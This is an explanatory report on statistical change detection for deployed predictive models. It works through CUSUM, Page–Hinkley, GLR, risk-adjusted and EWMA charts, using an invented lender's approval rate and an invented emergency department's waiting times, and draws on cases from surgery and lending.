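# Detecting changes in the outcomes of deployed models: alarm thresholds, late labels and feedback

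## Outcome streams and what an alarm must decide

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics for detecting a change in a process while its data are still arriving. A sequential method uses only the data so far, and after each new observation it either raises an alarm or continues. Retrospective methods use a finished record to estimate when a past change happened. Sequential methods come from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s, E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) in 1954, and S. W. Roberts published what is now called the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959.

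Organisations now apply these methods to predictive models, whose failures are often hard to notice. A broken model usually keeps running and returning plausible scores while the decisions get worse. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at banks, financial technology firms, online retailers and an industrial company. One participant described a faulty filter that had thrown out a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed.

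This report uses two invented examples throughout, and the arithmetic about them comes from no published source. A lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications a day and approves 60% of them. A hospital emergency department uses a model to rank arriving patients by urgency, and patients wait 46 minutes on average. Each organisation has an *outcome stream*, a sequence of results that it records as it uses the model.

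### Four things to watch

| | Lender | Emergency department | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Incomes, debts, amounts requested | Ages, vital signs, mode of arrival | At once |
| Model outputs | Predicted risk of default | Urgency scores | At once |
| Operational outcomes | Approval rate | Waiting times | Within minutes or hours |
| Labelled performance | Predictions against actual repayment | Scores against final diagnoses | Days to years later, or never |

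Inputs are the quickest to check, and a chart of them will show a missing field or a sudden influx of younger applicants. It can miss a change in what the inputs mean. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, as when flu becomes more common in winter. In concept drift, the relationship itself changes. Suppose a large employer near the lender is about to close. Its workers' applications look the same as they did last year, but applicants with the same income now default more often, and a chart of incomes will not show this.

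Monitoring model outputs has the same blind spot, because the scores of an unchanged model can move only if its inputs move. Teams still monitor outputs because a single number can reflect problems from many sources. In six of the seven focus groups, practitioners tracked the distribution of predictions. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem in either the population or the model, but could not tell which from the jump alone. Such a jump also doesn't show that predictions have become less accurate, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, their review of 94 academic and industry sources.

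Operational outcomes, such as loan approvals, are what happens to people once the organisation has acted on the model's scores. They depend on the model and on everything between it and the decision, including cut-offs and business rules that staff set by hand. A fault anywhere upstream can therefore change the approval rate, but the change is poor evidence of the cause. The rate may fall because the model broke, because weaker applicants applied, or because the credit committee raised the cut-off.

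Upstart, a US lending marketplace built on AI models, faced this difficulty in 2025. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that the company's conversion rate had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter. With about two million applications in the quarter, random variation in the number of loans would move that rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so something had changed. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives attributed most of the fall to models that had become more cautious in response to economic signals. The chief executive said the models were "maybe overreacting", but also that the system was behaving exactly as designed. The chief technology officer attributed part of the reaction to sampling error in the repayment data used for the model's calibration (the agreement between predicted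 risks and the rates at which events occur). He added that the mix of applicants can also move the conversion rate in any quarter.

The measure had changed too. In its results announcement, Upstart (2025) defines the rate as loans made divided by rate inquiries, so a customer who turns down an offer lowers it just as a refusal does. According to a footnote, the company began including home-loan inquiries in the denominator that quarter, and doing so earlier would have lowered past rates by less than half a point. Measured the same way in both periods, the rate therefore fell by between 2.8 and 3.3 points. An alarm would have correctly signalled a change, but people would still have had to work out what lay behind it.

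Performance measured against labels comes closest to what the organisation wants to know. A *label* is the true result that shows whether a prediction was right, such as repayment or a diagnosis. Labels arrive late, declined applicants never produce one, and using the model can change the results it is judged by. Even prompt and complete labels may not show why accuracy dropped. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy can drop because harder cases have arrived or because the old relationships between inputs and outcomes no longer hold. These two causes need different remedies.

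Dolin and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether the data have the same distribution as before from the question of whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ, which the user sets in advance. If M₀ is performance before and M₁ is performance now, the second question is whether M₀ − M₁ exceeds τ. A change that lowers performance by more than τ is a *harmful shift*. The distinction matters most when data are plentiful. The lender makes 90,000 decisions in 90 days, so a half-point change in the approval rate would be three standard errors from the baseline, which is strong evidence of a change even if that change may not matter to anybody.

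### Ordinary variation and real change

Quality engineers call the predictable scatter of a stable process *common-cause variation*, and an unexpected change in the process *special-cause variation*. If the lender's decisions are independent, its daily count of approvals has a standard deviation of about 15, so 585 on Monday and 615 on Tuesday need no explanation. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts blood pressure, whose maker specifies errors within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. Errors that fit this specification are common-cause variation. Special-cause variation would occur if the hospital adopted new guidelines for treating low blood pressure and this changed the link between medication history and later blood pressure.

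Some large variation is ordinary. Emergency departments fill up at certain hours and in certain seasons, and a monitor with a fixed expected value of 46 minutes will raise an alarm every busy evening. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value from known sources of variation and then charting the differences from it. For announced changes, they recommend the simpler step of having the monitoring team follow hospital news and join the mailing lists. Similarly, if the lender's credit committee raises the cut-off on 1 March, a team that knows about the change can explain that day's fall in approvals without a statistical test.

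Changes can also be sudden, gradual or temporary. A software release that swaps two input fields moves the approval rate overnight. A slow turnover in who applies moves it over months, so no single day marks the change, although the basic theory assumes that one does. A flood that closes half the treatment rooms for a weekend lengthens waits temporarily. *Prevention of inadvertent perioperative hypothermia as a quality indicator in anesthesia* reports both a lasting and a temporary change in the share of surgical patients who became too cold. The mean share fell from 23.6% in 2014–2016 to 11.6% in 2017–2022. It rose to 32.4% in one quarter of 2019, then fell to 4.2% in the next, after a refresher session for staff. If the team had taken the bad quarter as its new baseline, almost any later result would have looked like an improvement.

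### Why a daily significance test fails

The lender could monitor approvals by running an ordinary significance test each morning on the previous day's decisions. At the 5% level, the test flags any day with fewer than 570 or more than 630 approvals. A one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm is reasonable for a single day, but a year of independent daily tests will produce about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05), and the chance of having none in two weeks is only 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. After investigating a dozen false alarms, staff may not look carefully when there is a real fault.

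Testing all the decisions since launch each morning does not help. Each test can raise a false alarm, so with a fixed 5% cut-off the probability of at least one still climbs towards certainty. Months of good data also dilute any late change.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. If the lender divides its 5% by 365, the chance of any false alarm in the year stays near 5%, and the limits widen to about 59 approvals either side of 600. If a fault then lowers the approval rate to 58%, the chance of crossing the limit on a given day is about 0.6%. The alarm therefore takes close to six months on average, and in that time the lender turns away some 3,500 people it would otherwise have approved. Over 30 days combined, an approval rate of 58% is seven standard errors below the baseline, but the daily test can't detect this because it uses only one day's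 data at a time.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss" and show the benefit of accumulating evidence on one simulated stream. The mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but on this stream it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

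### The terms of the bargain

The *baseline* is the stream's behaviour while nothing is wrong, and the *changepoint* is the unknown moment at which its distribution changes. A *stopping rule* determines when to raise the alarm, using only the observations so far. It usually raises the alarm when a monitoring statistic reaches a set value, the *alarm threshold*, which quality engineers call a control limit. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of observations, between a real change and the alarm.

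False alarms are measured in two ways. The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. It is written E∞[T], where T is the time of the alarm and the subscript means that no changepoint occurs. The reciprocal of the ARL is the false alarm rate. The *false alarm probability* is the chance of at least one alarm within a stated period when nothing has changed. The lender's daily 5% test has an ARL of 20 daily observations and a false alarm probability of 51% over two weeks.

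When the changepoint is unknown and no probabilities are attached to its possible dates, a false alarm probability is not well defined without a stated period. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the theory therefore uses the mean time to a false alarm. Delay also needs a convention, because it depends on how close the statistic was to the threshold when the change came. Xie and colleagues describe two conventions. Gary Lorden's takes the least favourable run of data before the change, while Moshe Pollak's is less pessimistic and averages over the runs that have not yet set off an alarm. Both then take the worst possible changepoint.

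### Setting the baseline

These quantities can be calculated only once the team has defined what normal is, so monitoring starts with a baseline phase. The team picks a stretch of past data, checks that it is stable, and estimates its average and spread. It then holds those figures fixed, because a baseline that updates every week will absorb a slow deterioration. In *Quality improvement collaborative to increase access to caesarean sections*, a project in Bihar, India, the team confirmed that the share of caesarean births was stable and then froze its mean until the first special-cause signal, so one or two stray points did not change it. In *Enhancing Pediatric Obesity Management through Quality Improvement*, the team counted six or more consecutive points on one side of the centre line as a lasting shift, and recalculated the line only after such a signal.

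An abnormal baseline period can cause false alarms or hide real problems. Suppose the lender sets its baseline during a marketing campaign that draws unusually strong applicants, and approves 63% of them. When approvals return to 60%, the daily 5% test raises an alarm on about half of all days, even though nothing is wrong. If instead a data fault held approvals at 57% during the baseline month, the stream will look normal if the same fault returns a year later. An abnormal spread in the baseline can also hide problems. An emergency department that takes its baseline from an epidemic winter will set limits so wide that a lasting rise from 46 minutes to 55 may go unnoticed.

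A short baseline causes an error that is harder to notice. When the lender estimates its approval rate from thirty ordinary days, the estimate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. An error of that size hardly affects a daily test, but a statistic that adds up small deviations will also add up the baseline error.

Sometimes no past period can serve as a baseline. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, wanted to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results had varied so much around the 2010–11 season that old records could not justify a threshold. They instead defined the baseline as an average points difference of −1 or worse per game, and the change of interest as an average above +1. The lender could likewise treat any approval rate between 59% and 61% as normal. The baseline would then depend on what the organisation is prepared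 to accept rather than on past data.

There is little evidence on which of these choices works best for deployed models. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine evaluate it in live production. Most of the practical advice on baselines comes from factories and hospital wards. One of the older lessons from those settings is that a process can be stable and still perform badly. If the lender's model has been wrong about self-employed applicants since its first day, that error is part of the baseline, and a monitor that detects only change will never raise an alarm about it.

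## CUSUM charts for approval rates and other yes-or-no outcomes

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) carries evidence over from one day to the next in a running total, unlike the lender's daily test. The total tends to rise once the process has changed and to fall back while nothing is wrong. Before starting a CUSUM, the lender has to specify the baseline approval rate, 60%, and a changed rate that it wants to detect quickly, say 55%.

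### Scoring each decision

Each decision gets a score, its *log-likelihood ratio*, which is the natural logarithm of the result's probability after the change divided by its probability before. For a fall in the approval rate from 60% to 55%, an approval scores log(0.55/0.60) = −0.087 and a decline scores log(0.45/0.40) = +0.118. The probabilities of independent decisions multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum of the scores over any run of decisions measures how strongly that run favours a rate of 55% over 60%.

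One decline is weak evidence of a change, since the lender normally declines 40% of applicants. The average score is more informative, at −0.0051 per decision when the approval rate is 60% and +0.0051 when it is 55%. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms*, base their treatment on this change of sign, which occurs for any two distinct distributions.

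If l_t is the score of decision t, the CUSUM is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l_t), starting from S_0 = 0,

and the alarm comes at the first decision for which S_t reaches the alarm threshold h. Ten invented decisions show the arithmetic:

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Approve | Decline | Decline | Approve | Approve | Approve | Decline | Decline | Approve | Decline |
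| Score | −0.087 | +0.118 | +0.118 | −0.087 | −0.087 | −0.087 | +0.118 | +0.118 | −0.087 | +0.118 |
| S_t | 0 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.267 |

The three approvals at decisions 4 to 6 cancel the two early declines. They would take the total below zero, to −0.025, so the total restarts from zero.

Suppose the lender sets h at 8, based on how it weighs false alarms against delay. An unbroken run of declines would then raise an alarm only after 68 decisions. The ARL is about 640,000 decisions, or 21 months, by a standard approximation that treats the total as a random walk. A real fall to 55% raises an alarm after about 1,400 decisions, or a day and a half.

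### Why the total restarts at zero

Without the restart, a long good period would delay the detection of a later fault. After a year at 60%, the sum of the scores would be about −1,860. If the approval rate then fell to 55%, the sum would rise by 0.0051 per decision and take almost another year to return to zero.

The restart also means that the lender doesn't need to know when the change began. To consider every possible changepoint separately, the lender would add up the scores from each decision j to the present and take the largest sum as its evidence. The recursion produces this maximum, or zero if every sum is negative, while storing only one number. Whenever the scores since some starting point add up to less than zero, dropping them gives a larger sum, so the best starting point never lies before a restart. In the table, the sum at decision 10 is 0.155 for a change at decision 1,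 0.242 for one at decision 2 and 0.267 for one at decision 7. The largest sum, 0.267, equals S_10.

The search also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is the first decision after the most recent restart. If the alarm comes on Thursday and the most recent restart was on Tuesday afternoon, staff can start by checking whatever the lender released on Tuesday.

Page derived the same rule from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum crosses an upper limit, which favours a change, or a lower limit, which favours no change. Page proposed restarting the test each time it ended in favour of no change. He set the lower limit at zero by intuition, and later proofs showed that this was the best choice.

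### Daily counts, two directions and the Page–Hinkley form

Many streams consist of measurements or daily totals, which a normal distribution often describes well. If the mean moves from μ₀ to μ₀ + δ and the standard deviation σ stays the same, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is (δ/σ²)(x − μ₀ − δ/2). The factor in front only changes the scale of the threshold, so practitioners leave it out. To watch for changes in both directions they run two totals:

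S⁺_t = max(0, S⁺_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

S⁻_t = max(0, S⁻_(t−1) + μ₀ − x_t − k)

Here k = δ/2 is the *reference value*, half the change the chart is meant to detect, and the chart raises an alarm when either total reaches h. For the lender's daily count of approvals, μ₀ is 600, so a chart meant to detect a fall to 550 has k = 25. Each day adds 575 minus the count to S⁻. If S⁻ starts at zero, four days with 570, 561, 580 and 556 approvals bring it to 5, 19, 14 and then 33.

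A common setting is k = σ/2 with h = 4σ. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) describe these values in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* and apply a CUSUM to the inputs of medical imaging models. They reduced each day's scans to one number, the average distance from the training images, and introduced unsuitable scans halfway through a simulated stream. The method detected a drift from adult to child chest X-rays within a day. This change was artificial and fairly stark, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects subtler ones.

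Waiting for a daily total delays an alarm, which is a problem when each outcome matters. For this reason, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, update their charts after every operation. They also argue for monitoring both increases and decreases in the death rate, because a chart for increases becomes less sensitive to a later deterioration if a surgical team's death rate falls below its baseline or if the baseline was too high to begin with. An alarm for improvement is a signal to re-estimate the baseline.

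Software for detecting drift in data streams often includes a CUSUM variant called the *Page–Hinkley test*. It keeps a sum m_t of the terms x_t − x̄_t − δ, where x̄_t is the mean of all observations so far and δ is here a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest past value by a threshold λ. Subtracting the lowest past value has the same effect as restarting the sum at zero. If x is 1 for a decline and 0 for an approval, the mean is fixed at 0.40 and the tolerance is 0.025, then the test with a threshold of 39 is almost equivalent to the lender's chart with its threshold of 8.

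The important difference is the running mean. With it, the team doesn't need a separate baseline phase, but a change gradually becomes part of the mean against which the test measures it. If the lender restarts the test and the approval rate falls from 60% to 55% after 1,000 decisions, the running mean is 57.5% after another 1,000, so the test then measures only half the fall. For streams whose mean jumps repeatedly, Basseville and Nikiforov describe a cycle in which the team estimates the mean over an initial stretch with the detector off, keeps updating it once the detector is running, and estimates it again after each alarm. This suits a process with no single correct level, but a fixed baseline is safer for a lender that wants approvals to stay at 60%.

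### What the optimality theorems guarantee

CUSUM is well regarded among sequential methods because of two theorems. Both assume that observations are independent and follow one distribution before the changepoint and another after it, and that the analyst knows both distributions exactly and computes the scores from them. Delay here means the mean delay in Lorden's worst case.

Lorden (1971) proved in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case mean delay to the smallest achievable one tends to 1 as the required ARL grows without limit. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is optimal for any required ARL, not only in the limit. A CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly the required ARL has the smallest worst-case mean delay of all stopping rules with at least that ARL.

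The total can never fall below zero, so the worst case, with the longest mean delay, is a change that arrives when the total is at zero. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that this worst-case delay is the same for every changepoint, so analysts need to compute it only for a change at the start. The lender's 1,400 decisions is a worst-case mean delay, and a change that arrives when the total is already high will take less time to detect on average.

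Despite the theorems, CUSUM is not the fastest rule for every possible change time. A chart that starts partway up to its threshold will detect a fault present at launch sooner than one that starts at zero. Shin and colleagues note that CUSUM is only asymptotically optimal under Pollak's milder measure of delay.

The lender satisfies none of the assumptions perfectly. It has to estimate its baseline approval rate. If a thirty-day estimate is 60% but the true rate is 59.4%, about two standard errors lower, the ARL drops from 640,000 decisions to about 155,000 even though the approval rate hasn't changed. Decisions may also depend on one another. A broker might send forty similar applications in one morning, and the lender would probably treat them alike, but the chart counts each as separate evidence. *Quickest Change Detection* presents an extension by Tze Leung Lai that scores each observation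 given the ones before it. The extension remains asymptotically optimal under suitable conditions, but the team needs a model of the dependence.

Uncertainty about the rates themselves is simpler to handle. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) treats the case in which the analyst knows only a set of possible distributions before the change and another set after it. Under certain conditions, the best rule for the worst case is an ordinary CUSUM for the *least favourable* pair, which for an approval rate means the two rates that are closest together. If the lender regards anything from 59% to 61% as normal and anything at or below 55% as a fault, it should compute its scores from 59% and 55%. The resulting chart has a longer detection delay than one built for the true rates.

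### Falls of an unexpected size

The lender chose 55% before it knew what would go wrong. The average score on its chart is zero at an approval rate of about 57.5%, and below that rate the total climbs steadily. If the rate falls from 60% to 58%, the average score is still slightly negative, so the total keeps drifting back to zero and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of declines.

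The table compares three charts, designed to detect falls to 58%, 55% and 50%, with thresholds that give each an ARL of about 640,000 decisions. Each entry is the approximate mean number of decisions between the change and the alarm.

| Real approval rate | Chart for 58% | Chart for 55% | Chart for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 6,400 | 11,700 | 38,000 |
| 55% | 1,800 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 830 | 500 | 410 |

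Each chart is the fastest at detecting the fall it was built for, as the theorem implies. The chart for 58% needs 420 more decisions than the best chart to detect a fall to 50%, which is less than half a day's work, but the chart for 50% takes over a month longer than the best chart to detect a fall to 58%. For a lender with this volume, building for too small a change seems to add less delay than building for too large a one, although a chart for small changes is also more sensitive to errors in the baseline.

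Even an imperfect choice compares well with the stricter daily test, which took nearly six months to detect a fall to 58%. A pair of CUSUMs for 58% and 62%, with equally rare false alarms, detects the same fall in about ten days.

Basseville and Nikiforov suggest designing the chart for the smallest change of interest, the most likely change, or the change that would do the most harm if it went undetected. The chart is optimal only for the size of change the team picks.

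The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) method estimates the size of the change from the data, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. For every possible changepoint, the method finds the new approval rate that best fits the decisions since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. The GLR value is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the last 5,000 decisions include 2,900 approvals (58%). The fixed scores for 55% add up to −5.0 over this stretch, whereas the GLR value is +4.1. For a sharp fall, such as 90 approvals in 200 decisions (45%), the fixed scores add up to 5.1 and the GLR value is 9.1. Because the method searches over more possibilities, it also picks up more chance patterns and needs a higher threshold for the same ARL.

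Lorden also proposed this method in his 1971 paper. For a broad class of distributions that includes yes-or-no outcomes, it detects any change asymptotically as fast as a CUSUM designed for that change. A related method averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible changes instead of picking the best fit, and has the same asymptotic property. For clinical AI, Feng and colleagues list CUSUM when the team can state the size of the shift and knows the mean and variance before it, and GLR methods otherwise.

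GLR has no simple recursion, so a direct implementation must keep the whole history and do more computation with every new decision. Searching only a recent window solves this, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the team does not know. A 1973 approximation by Lorden and I. Eisenberger needs less computation. It runs two CUSUMs together, one for small changes and one for large. The lender could run its charts for 58% and 50% side by side and raise both thresholds a little to keep the combined ARL where it was.

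### Adjusting for who applies

So far we have assumed that every applicant has the same 60% chance of approval, but in reality the chance varies between applicants, and the mix of applicants can change. Suppose half the lender's applicants have a 90% chance of approval and half have a 30% chance, which gives 60% overall. If the group with the lower chance grows to 60% of applicants, the approval rate falls to 54%, even though the lender treats each person as before. The ordinary chart raises an alarm after about 1,000 decisions.

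*Risk adjustment* means comparing each outcome with what was expected for that person, so that a change in who arrives is not mistaken for a change in the model. Steiner and colleagues built it into the CUSUM scores. They define the change as one that multiplies everyone's odds by a factor R, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying odds always gives a valid probability, whereas raising a probability of 0.9 by a fifth would give 1.08.

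If an applicant's expected chance of approval is q, the chance after the change is Rq/(1 − q + Rq). The scores follow from the same log-likelihood ratio as before:

- approval: log[R/(1 − q + Rq)]
- decline: log[1/(1 − q + Rq)]

With R = 0.8, which for an applicant at 0.6 is close to the fall already considered, the scores are:

| Expected chance of approval | Chance after the change | Score if approved | Score if declined |
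|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.878 | −0.025 | +0.198 |
| 0.6 | 0.545 | −0.095 | +0.128 |
| 0.3 | 0.255 | −0.161 | +0.062 |

Declining a strong applicant adds more than three times as much to the chart's total as declining a weak one. As long as the lender's behaviour is unchanged, the average score within every row is negative, so a change in the mix of applicants alone cannot make the total drift upwards. An alarm on the ordinary chart but not on the adjusted one suggests that different people are applying. The lender may well want to know that too, which is a reason to keep both charts.

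Steiner and colleagues devised the method for a problem in surgery. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, cite a study of a series of arterial switch operations in newborn babies, in which Marc de Leval and colleagues concluded that a CUSUM would have revealed an unacceptable number of deaths sooner. Those patients were similar enough for an unadjusted chart, but Poloniecki and colleagues warn that such a chart does not suit a unit with all kinds of patients and operations.

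Steiner and colleagues tested their version on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of the patients, 461 died within 30 days. The researchers used the first two years of data to relate the risk of death to the Parsonnet score, a standard summary of a heart patient's condition before surgery. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for the lowest scores to 86% for the highest. They ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death and another to detect a halving, each with an ARL of about 9,600 patients, or nine years at that centre.

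Without adjustment, the charts gave two misleading alarms. Trainee surgeons, whose patients had a death rate of 2.5%, appeared to be doing better than their colleagues, and the chart for a halving raised an alarm around March 1995. An experienced surgeon appeared to be doing worse, with an alarm just before the end of 1994. Both alarms disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had received easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones. Adjustment therefore removed alarms that had a plausible innocent explanation, but these retrospective runs don't show how quickly the charts would have detected a surgeon whose results had really deteriorated.

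A simpler chart adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths, so a patient with risk p scores 1 − p for a death and −p for survival. The team calculated that, with both charts set to an ARL of 9,600, the simpler chart would take 485 patients to signal a doubling of the odds of death, and the likelihood-based chart would take 215. The simpler chart needs a much higher threshold because its scores average zero when nothing is wrong, so its total has no tendency to fall back down.

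### When the risk model is wrong

Any error in the expected chances also affects the adjusted chart. Suppose the lender's calculation ignores self-employment, and self-employed applicants with a stated chance of 0.9 have a true chance of 0.8. Each of them adds an average of 0.020 to the total, even though the lender has always treated them this way. If all other applicants are evenly split between true chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the total starts to drift upwards once the self-employed exceed about 16% of applicants. The lender then gets an alarm caused by a change in the mix of applicants, which the adjustment was meant to prevent.

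Surgical risk scores have similar gaps. Steiner and colleagues point out that the Parsonnet score deliberately leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries. Both require judgement, and a surgeon who overstated their severity, knowingly or not, could raise the expected risk so far that the results always looked better than predicted. The centre's records also had a bias that no patient score could correct. When a trainee ran into serious difficulty, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's. This made trainees look better than their patients' scores implied and consultants look worse.

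To see how much chance error in the baseline sample might distort the charts, the team resampled its 2,218 baseline operations 1,000 times, with replacement, and refitted the risk model each time. For the trainees, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting totals stayed within the limits throughout. For the experienced surgeon, the 95th percentile briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995. This check can't reveal a missing risk factor, because every resample lacks the same factor.

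The adjusted chart can also miss a fault in a deployed model if the lender takes the expected chances of approval from that model's own score. A fault that wrongly lowers the scores of good applicants then lowers their expected chances as well, so the resulting declines look normal. A separate calculation, fitted to baseline decisions and then frozen, avoids this circularity, but it still fails if it reads the same corrupted field as the model. For example, if a software error halves every applicant's recorded income, the frozen calculation will also predict more declines, and the adjusted chart may not raise an alarm even when the ordinary chart does.

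## EWMA charts for waiting times

Waiting times are measured in minutes rather than recorded as a yes or no, and staff find a chart easier to follow if it is in minutes too. An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives older results less and less weight. In the invented emergency department, the mean wait is 46 minutes. Suppose its daily means have a standard deviation σ of 6 minutes.

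After each day the department updates the average:

z_t = a x_t + (1 − a) z_(t−1), starting from z_0 = 46.

Here x_t is the day's mean wait and a is the *smoothing weight*, a number above 0 and at most 1. With a = 0.1, a day averaging 56 minutes moves z from 46 to 0.1 × 56 + 0.9 × 46 = 47. Today's result has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the result from ten days ago 3.5%. The latest seven days account for about half of the average. A larger a gives more weight to recent days. With a = 1, there is no averaging across days, and the chart becomes Shewhart's original chart, which tests each day separately.

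### Setting the limits

If the days are independent, the variance of z is the sum of each day's variance multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var(z_t) = σ² × a/(2 − a) × [1 − (1 − a)^(2t)].

The term in square brackets approaches 1 as the chart runs. With a = 0.1, the standard deviation of z reaches 94% of its final value after ten days, so most teams use the final value from the start and set the limits at

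46 ± L σ √(a/(2 − a)).

The *limit width* L is the number of standard deviations of z between the centre line and each limit. For the department, the standard deviation of z is 6 × 0.229 = 1.38 minutes. With L = 2.814, the limits are 42.1 and 49.9 minutes.

The value 2.814 comes from Lucas and Saccucci's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (1990). They divided the range between the limits into narrow intervals, worked out the probability of the EWMA moving from each interval to every other in one step, and calculated the ARL from those probabilities. For independent, normally distributed observations, a = 0.1 and L = 2.814 give an ARL of 500 if the chart starts at the baseline mean, and 492 if it has been running for some time. The department would therefore have a false alarm about once every 16 months.

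Suppose waits rise permanently to 52 minutes. Without random variation, z would be 46.6 after one day, 48.5 after five and 49.9 after ten, when it would just cross the upper limit. Random variation can make the alarm come earlier or later, and the tables give a mean delay of 10.3 days.

The best smoothing weight depends on the size of the change to be detected. For an ARL of 500, Lucas and Saccucci found that the weight that gives the fastest detection is 0.05 for a change of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and about 0.36 for two. The department's weight of 0.1 is close to the best for the six-minute rise, which the best possible chart would detect in 10.2 days. J. S. Hunter had proposed using the weight that best forecasts the next observation in past data. Lucas and Saccucci preferred to base the weight on the changes the chart must detect in future, because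 past data may not contain them.

### Comparison with single-day charts and CUSUM

A single-day chart with an ARL of 500 days has limits 3.09 standard deviations from the mean, at 27.5 and 64.5 minutes. The table converts results from Lucas and Saccucci into minutes for the department. Each entry is the mean number of days from a lasting rise to the alarm. Every chart has an ARL of 500 days.

| Rise in mean wait | Single-day chart | EWMA, a = 0.25 | EWMA, a = 0.1 | EWMA, a = 0.03 |
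|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 374 | 170 | 106 | 77 |
| 3 minutes | 201 | 48 | 31 | 29 |
| 6 minutes | 55 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| 12 minutes | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 18 minutes | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 24 minutes | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The single-day chart is the fastest only for rises of about 18 minutes or more, and there it is less than a day faster than the EWMA at a = 0.1. For a six-minute rise, it takes more than six weeks longer than that EWMA. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charts of a ratio in short production runs. In some of its settings, the EWMA chart detected increases of 1% to 5% in 15% to 40% less time than a single-point chart, and the two were about equally fast for increases of 10% or more.

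The choice between EWMA and CUSUM makes less difference. The next table, again from Lucas and Saccucci, gives mean delays in days for a CUSUM with k = σ/2 and h = 5σ and an EWMA with a = 0.139. Both charts have an ARL of 459 days and have been running for some time when waits rise. The last column gives the delay if the EWMA is at or near its lower limit at that point.

| Rise in mean wait | CUSUM | EWMA | EWMA starting near its lower limit |
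|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| 6 minutes | 9.6 | 9.8 | 13 |
| 12 minutes | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 18 minutes | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The EWMA detects changes slightly faster than the CUSUM when they are smaller than the one it was designed for, and slightly slower when they are larger. Lucas and Saccucci concluded that the difference matters little in practice, and advised organisations that mostly use one of the two to keep using it.

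These figures assume that the team knows the true baseline mean and standard deviation. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, examined what happens when the team has to estimate them. They simulated 50,000 baseline samples and used each to set up all three charts for an ARL of 200. The single-point chart's actual ARL varied most. With baselines of 50 single observations, its standard deviation was 1,362, so a team could not tell from the chart's settings how often false alarms would occur. The EWMA's ARL varied least and tended to be closer to 200 than the CUSUM's, which was usually higher. These results favour the EWMA, but the study measured only false alarms, and a chart with a higher ARL may also take longer to detect a real change. Zwetsloot and Woodall also tuned the EWMA to slightly smaller changes than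 the CUSUM, which could account for part of the difference.

### Inertia

The last column of the table above reflects a weakness called *inertia*. Suppose a quiet holiday fortnight has brought the department's z down to its lower limit of 42.1, and waits then rise to 52 minutes. Ignoring random variation, z needs 15 days instead of ten to reach the upper limit. A CUSUM for longer waits avoids this because it restarts at zero.

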